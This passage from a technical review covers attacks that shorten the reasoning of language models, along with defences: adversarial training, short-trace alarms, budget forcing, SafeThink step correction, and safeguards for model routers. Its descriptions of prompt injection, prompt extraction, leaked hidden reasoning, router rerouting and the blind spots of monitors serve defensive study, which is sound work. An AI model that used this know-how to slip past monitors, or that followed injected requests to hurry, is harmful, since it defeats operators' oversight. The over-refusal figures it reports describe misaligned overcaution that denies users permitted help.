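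Peng and colleagues' experiments with RECAP suggest that inserting flawed reasoning into half of the harmful prompts works better than inserting it into all of them. With all of them, the model became less safe than at intermediate shares, because it never practised starting a safe trace by itself. The inserted reasoning also has to steer the model toward an unsafe answer. Starting the traces with safe reasoning worked worse than inserting nothing, since the model could earn its reward by continuing that reasoning.

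Some of the tasks should require reasoning, such as sums with planted wrong answers. Otherwise the model could pass by refusing quickly, as Kim and colleagues' model did when it trained only on harmful prompts. This would be a form of adversarial training, so the developer would also need to test the model on wordings left out of training, because it may still obey requests to hurry that are phrased in new ways.

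### What the training costs

Over-refusal is the best-documented drawback. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, it rose in every case where a defence reduced attack success. One method that Wang and colleagues compared with DuoAlign made Qwen3.5-4B safe in both modes on 91.7% of the harder requests, but the model then answered only 3.7% of harmless requests in both modes.

RECAP shows that making a model safer doesn't have to make it less helpful. The 8B model became much safer and also more helpful on suspicious-looking requests, probably because a fifth of its training prompts were harmless requests of this kind, some with reasoning that the model had to overrule in order to help.

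Training can also make a model think for longer. On harmless requests that look suspicious, DuoAlign lengthened the average trace by 30% for Qwen3.5-4B and 19% for Qwen3.5-9B, but did not change it for Gemma. RECAP's traces were slightly longer than those from ordinary training on safety and over-refusal prompts, and shorter on maths. Kim and colleagues' model used an average of 290 tokens to reason about requests for hate speech and 457 for requests for advice that needs a qualified professional. Extra thought seems reasonable for borderline requests, but a user would find it annoying on a plain factual question, and the studies give little evidence on how much longer the models think about those.

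A model that keeps reasoning whatever anyone says would also keep reasoning when someone has a good reason to want a quick answer. Operators, for example, can save tokens by ending the reasoning early. Zhu and colleagues used a monitor that closed the thinking block once it judged that a model had reasoned enough. This cut the tokens that four DeepSeek-R1 models used on 500 competition problems by 69% to 74%, with no loss of accuracy. Recovery training teaches a model to start thinking again after someone closes the block, so it would work against these savings too.

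Training for safe short answers largely avoids the conflict, since the user still gets a fast reply. Where a task does need reasoning, a developer could train the model to follow requests to hurry from the user or operator, and ignore those that come from a web page or an email. Even then, if a user asks for a quick summary of a document that contains a hidden instruction, the request to hurry is legitimate, and the model may think too little to notice the instruction.

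## Controlling and monitoring reasoning length while the model runs

An operator who can't retrain a model can count its reasoning tokens and step in when the reasoning looks too short. An alarm for short reasoning should catch an attack that removes nearly all of it, but it will miss the modest cuts most prompts make, and most of the requests it flags will be harmless. Forcing open models to reason longer helped them ignore injected instructions but didn't help them refuse harmful requests. When models that read images received harmful requests, correcting the first few steps of their reasoning worked much better than cutting it short.

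### An alarm for short traces

Zaremba and colleagues pointed out that a defender can observe a think-less attack because the model uses unusually little compute. They suggested that monitors could flag such cases but did not report testing one.

A trace is only unusually short compared with something. Three hundred tokens may be plenty for converting a date and far too few for a tax question. An operator could group past requests by model, effort setting and kind of task, and record the usual lengths in each group. Because a few traces are very long, it helps to compare logarithms. If L is the length of a trace, m is the median for its group and σ is the spread of the logarithms, the score is

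z = (ln L − ln m) / σ

In a hypothetical group with a median of 2,000 tokens, a spread of 0.7 and normally distributed scores, an alarm that flags the shortest 2% of ordinary traces would go off below about 475 tokens. The table shows how often it would go off if an attack shortened every trace by the same proportion.

| Cut in the typical trace | Attacked traces flagged |
|---|---|
| 14% | 3% |
| 50% | 14% |
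| 80% | 60% |
| 90% | 89% |

In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, adding an urgent sentence shortened reasoning by at most 14% on either reasoning model. An alarm that monitors reasoning length is unlikely to catch a cut that small, but the cut may also do little for the attacker.

The operator should estimate the expected reasoning length from the user's task, excluding any documents that strangers wrote. Otherwise, an attacker's text that makes the task look easy would lower both the expected and the actual length. Harmless documents can also shorten reasoning, and irrelevant text cut one model's reasoning by two-thirds in tests by Rodionov and colleagues. The operator should therefore compare each trace with traces from prompts of similar length.

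Comparing the length of the reasoning with its normal length doesn't help at some steps of an agent's work. Claude often skips thinking after it receives a tool's results, and an attacker can't shorten reasoning that is normally absent. The alarm would also miss most of OpenAI's other attacks, which left the reasoning the same length or made it longer.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1 in 1,000 prompts is a think-less attack. The alarm catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 2% of the other prompts. Out of 100,000 prompts:

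- 100 are attacks, and the alarm flags 90 of them.
- 99,900 are harmless, and the alarm flags 1,998 of them.

Only 90 of the 2,088 flagged prompts, or about 4%, are attacks. Half of the flagged prompts would be attacks if the alarm wrongly flagged only about 0.09% of harmless prompts.

An operator who refused every flagged prompt would therefore turn away about 22 harmless requests for each attack stopped. It would be better to rerun the flagged prompts with more reasoning. In the earlier invented example, an attack succeeded 40% of the time on short traces and 5% on normal ones. Without an alarm, 40 attacks succeed if all 100 shorten the trace. If the operator reruns the 90 flagged attacks at normal length, 4.5 of them succeed on average, along with 4 of the 10 that were missed, for a total of 8.5. This requires a second run for about 2% of all prompts.

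Rerunning the model works only if the second run is longer. The text that shortened the first run could also shorten the second, so the operator would have to remove that text or control the length from outside. For an agent, the check also has to happen before it acts, since rerunning the model won't undo an email that has already been sent.

The value of any alarm depends on what happens after it. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) studied a different signal, whether a model remarks on an injection it has read. An attacker who knew which model was answering could lower GPT-5.4's rate of noticing injections by 19.6 percentage points. In a simulation where a fallback model took over when the first model raised no flag, that attack increased or reduced the estimated harm, depending on the fallback model.

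### Reasoning outside the thinking block

An alarm that counts only thinking tokens would miss the reasoning that hybrid models do in their answers. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the hybrid model Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, against Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model of similar size. On problems from AIME 2024, the hybrid model averaged 4,062 tokens and solved 24%, while the chat model averaged 1,729 tokens and solved 6.7%. Words such as "wait" and "hmm" appeared 184 times in the hybrid model's answers and never in the chat model's.

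The researchers then used another model, gpt-oss-20b, to judge the outputs of three Qwen3 models on maths and science questions. With thinking off, it classified 92% to 100% of the visible answers as containing reasoning. This may exaggerate the problem, because any worked solution to a maths problem would probably count as reasoning.

Counting the whole output creates the opposite error, because a model that skipped its reasoning and wrote a long essay would appear to have thought at length. An operator should record both counts and compare each with what is normal for the task.

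Developers can train a hybrid model to reason less in its answers, which would make the count of thinking tokens more informative. Wang and colleagues used more data and taught the model to reason before teaching it to switch modes. On 500 competition problems, this cut average output with thinking off from 1,086 tokens to 586, while accuracy stayed at about 63%. On a set of science and technology questions, however, outputs became half as long and accuracy fell from 81% to 61%, apparently because the lost reasoning had been useful.

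### Setting the length from outside

In July 2025, Wu and colleagues used budget forcing on 12 open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, from the DeepSeek-R1, Qwen and Phi families. They ended each reasoning trace at a set budget, between 100 and 16,000 tokens, and added "Wait" if the model tried to stop sooner.

The researchers tested three kinds of attack. In the prompt injections, a passage of text contained an unrelated question, and the model had to ignore it. One example followed a paragraph on accounting law with a question about what books are made of. In prompt extraction, a user tried to get the model to reveal a secret passcode from its instructions. The third test used 450 plainly harmful requests. These are approximate results for the models that the paper gives as examples:

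| Attack | Model | Resisted at 100 tokens | Resisted at 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | QwQ-32B | 35% | 75% |
| Prompt extraction | QwQ-32B | 60% | 80% |
| Harmful requests | Qwen3-8B | 70% | 70% |

Wu and colleagues attribute the gains to explicit rules in the prompts, which told the models not to follow instructions in the data or reveal secrets. A longer trace gave a model more chance to notice and apply these rules. The harmful requests came with no such rules, and the researchers suggest that these requests are also more ambiguous.

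This experiment supplies half of the controlled test missing from OpenAI's work on think-less attacks, because it shortens the trace without changing the prompt. For QwQ-32B, the injections succeeded 65% of the time with 100 tokens of reasoning and 25% with 16,000, and the wording of the prompt can't explain the difference. An attacker would probably gain less than those 40 percentage points, though. The software may have stretched QwQ's traces well beyond their natural length, and the urgent sentence and the plain instruction not to think cut its output by only 8% to 16%. The injections were also harmless questions, which a model may resist less than an order to send someone's files to a stranger.

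### When the attacker can read the trace

The results reversed when Wu and colleagues checked the reasoning trace for unwanted content instead of the final answer. As the budget rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens, R1-Qwen-14B went from resisting about 90% of prompt injections by this measure to resisting less than 20%. Its resistance to prompt extraction fell by roughly 60%, and the models' resistance to harmful requests fell by 20% to 40%.

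The researchers explain this with a simple bound. If every token has at least a probability p of revealing something harmful, then the probability that a trace of L tokens reveals it at least once is

P ≥ 1 − (1 − p)^L

When the per-token leak probability p is one in 10,000, the bound on the probability of at least one leak is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. The risk varies from token to token in real traces, but extending a trace can't remove the leaks it already contains.

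How much this matters depends on the attacker's goal. A passcode that appears in a visible trace has leaked, even if the final answer omits it. If the model considers an injected question in its trace and then sets it aside, it has done what the operator wanted, but this measure can still count the trace as a failure. Wu and colleagues accept that the reversal matters less in practice for prompt injection.

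Hiding the trace does not remove every risk. In a public competition, participants got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal hidden reasoning at least ten times each, in fewer than 8,000 attempts. Some models also call tools while they reason, so an injection could cause harm before any answer appears. Wu and colleagues simulated this by telling open models that they could make such calls in the trace. Phi-4-reasoning resisted all the injections with 100 tokens of reasoning and about 87% of them with 8,000. But 100 tokens may have left no room to make a call, so the perfect score isn't evidence of better judgement.

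### What a minimum length guarantees

A minimum length forces the model to generate more tokens, but they may not contain useful reasoning. The model could restate the question or repeat a conclusion until it reaches the minimum. In *SAFECHAIN*, forced thinking made R1 models safer, whereas *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* found that it left decisions to refuse largely unchanged.

*Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that content matters. The researchers inserted short phrases into the reasoning of models under attack. Phrases that only asked for a rethink did little to make the next step safe, while similar phrases that mentioned safety worked. Extra computation alone was not enough either, since the safest of up to 20 sampled next steps still fell below the researchers' safety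 threshold. When a safety phrase was inserted first, two samples could be enough.

A fixed minimum also offers little protection on hard tasks. If a model needs 4,000 tokens to check a contract and an attacker's text cuts that to 1,000, a 1,000-token minimum changes nothing. It would also delay every simple request. A minimum based on the expected length for each task would work better, but it depends on the same estimate as the alarm.

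Budget forcing requires control over how the model generates text, which people who run open models have. Customers of commercial models usually lack that control, but they can count the tokens afterwards and try again at a higher effort setting.

### Correcting the first steps

Ghosal and colleagues built their findings into SafeThink, which they published in February 2026. It works as follows:

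1. The model writes one step of its reasoning.
2. A safety classifier, Llama-Guard-3, scores the trace so far on a scale from −1 to 1.
3. If the score is at least 0, the model continues as normal.
4. If the score is lower, SafeThink discards the step, inserts a reminder to think safely, and has the model write the step again.

The researchers chose the reminder from phrases that GPT-4 had suggested. They wanted one that usually led to a safe next step but changed the model's behaviour as little as possible. For a phrase s and the trace so far x, they minimised the distance between the model's next-step probabilities with and without the phrase:

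minimise D(π(· | x, s) ‖ π(· | x)), subject to P(safe next step | x, s) ≥ ρ

Here π gives the probabilities of possible next steps, ρ is the required probability of a safe step, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

The researchers tested SafeThink on six open models that reason about images and text. An attack counted as successful if any of three responses contained harmful content in its reasoning trace or answer. The table compares SafeThink with two ways of cutting the reasoning short and with SafePath's fixed opening reminder. The times are averages for the five models in the paper's timing comparison.

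| Method | Attack success | Accuracy on maths with images | Seconds per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 44.0% | 63.5% | 7.6 |
| Empty thinking block | 31.1% | 54.4% | 4.6 |
| One-sentence trace | 31.8% | 53.0% | 5.2 |
| SafePath | 31.8% | 60.9% | 7.3 |
| SafeThink | 5.3% | 63.5% | 7.9 |

Cutting the reasoning short made these models somewhat safer, as it did other open models, but lowered their accuracy by 9 to 11 points. SafeThink made them much safer with almost no loss of accuracy, and added about 0.3 seconds of delay. Allowing it to act only on the first one to three steps was usually enough.

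The delay on ordinary requests could be different, because the researchers timed the methods on jailbreak prompts, where a quick refusal can make up for the time spent on checks. Maths problems also rarely look dangerous, so accuracy on them is a poor measure of over-refusal. Over-refusal rose when Ri and colleagues tested other safety reminders. Raising the threshold from 0 to a stricter 0.3 lowered R1-Onevision's maths accuracy from 65.0% to 61.4%, because SafeThink then interrupted reasoning that was probably harmless.

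SafeThink acts early, which helps against a think-less prompt that removes only the end of a trace, because the classifier can still check the first steps. If the prompt empties the trace, there are no steps to correct, and the operator would need to check the answer instead. A classifier trained to spot harmful content would also miss a planted wrong sum, and probably an injected action that looks like routine work. The monitor by Zhu and colleagues, which stops risky thinking by closing the trace instead of correcting it, has the same limits.

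### Who may lower the effort

These measures all respond to text that has already reached the model. An operator can also decide which text may influence the amount of reasoning. If only a trusted setting can lower the effort, an attacker has to get the model itself to reason less. A router that chooses a model based on the wording of the whole prompt gives the attacker a second target.

Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025), in *Rerouting LLM Routers*, call a routing system's resistance to hostile input "control plane integrity", and many routers have little of it. According to news coverage cited in *RerouteGuard*, attackers added a short request for speed to harmful queries, which got GPT-5's router to send them to a faster, less secure model.

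The paper also measured such attacks on four open routers that chose between GPT-4o and the weaker Mixtral-8x7B. Each router normally sent about half of the 250 harmful test prompts to the weaker model. The attacker could see the router's scores and searched for text to put in front of each prompt.

| Router | Sent to weaker model after attack | Harmful answers, before | Harmful answers, after |
|---|---|---|---|
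| Matrix factorisation | 96.2% | 42.8% | 73.4% |
| Similarity to past queries | 72.6% | 45.2% | 58.9% |
| BERT classifier | 61.4% | 45.2% | 52.4% |
| Llama-3-8B classifier | 47.8% | 40.4% | 39.5% |

The switch from GPT-4o to Mixtral explains almost all of the harm in the first row. On these prompts, Mixtral gave harmful answers 76% of the time and GPT-4o 10.4%. The formula for separating length from wording also applies here, with the weaker model in place of a short trace. It gives 0.962 × 76% + 0.038 × 10.4% = 73.5%, almost exactly the measured rate. But neither model is a reasoning model, so the attack benefited from Mixtral's weaker safety training, not from any loss of reasoning.

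An attacker may not need to influence the router. Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025) found in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* that routers often chose by topic instead of difficulty, sending very simple coding questions to the stronger model. Of 50 plainly harmful requests, three open routers sent only 4%, 8% and 48% to the stronger model, and two commercial routers on Amazon Bedrock sent 10% and 69%. Adding words about maths or code to other queries switched 98% of the routers' choices to the stronger model. These routers evidently respond to surface wording, which an attacker controls.

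*RerouteGuard* proposes a detector that blocks suspicious queries before they reach the router. The detector caught over 99% of known attacks and wrongly flagged fewer than 2.5% of normal queries. With a false positive rate of 2.5%, if 1 query in 1,000 were an attack, only about 4% of blocked queries would be attacks, as with the length alarm.

Using one fixed model may be simpler than routing and almost as safe. Bhatti and Vaddina tested routers meant to send each request to the model least likely to answer it harmfully. On kinds of harm missing from the router's training data, routing reduced harmful answers by only 0.7 to 3.1 percentage points compared with the best single model chosen from the same data. On a benchmark of agents facing prompt injections, even a perfect router would have gained at most two points, because it had to choose a model before the injection arrived.

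An effort level chosen from the user's request has the same weakness. A request to summarise a web page looks easy, but the page may contain instructions. An operator could set a minimum effort for each kind of task, let users raise it but not lower it, and increase it whenever the agent reads material from an untrusted source. A router in such a system should see the user's request without the attached documents. The user's wording alone is still enough for a jailbreak, so the minimum has to be high enough for requests from users the operator doesn't trust.
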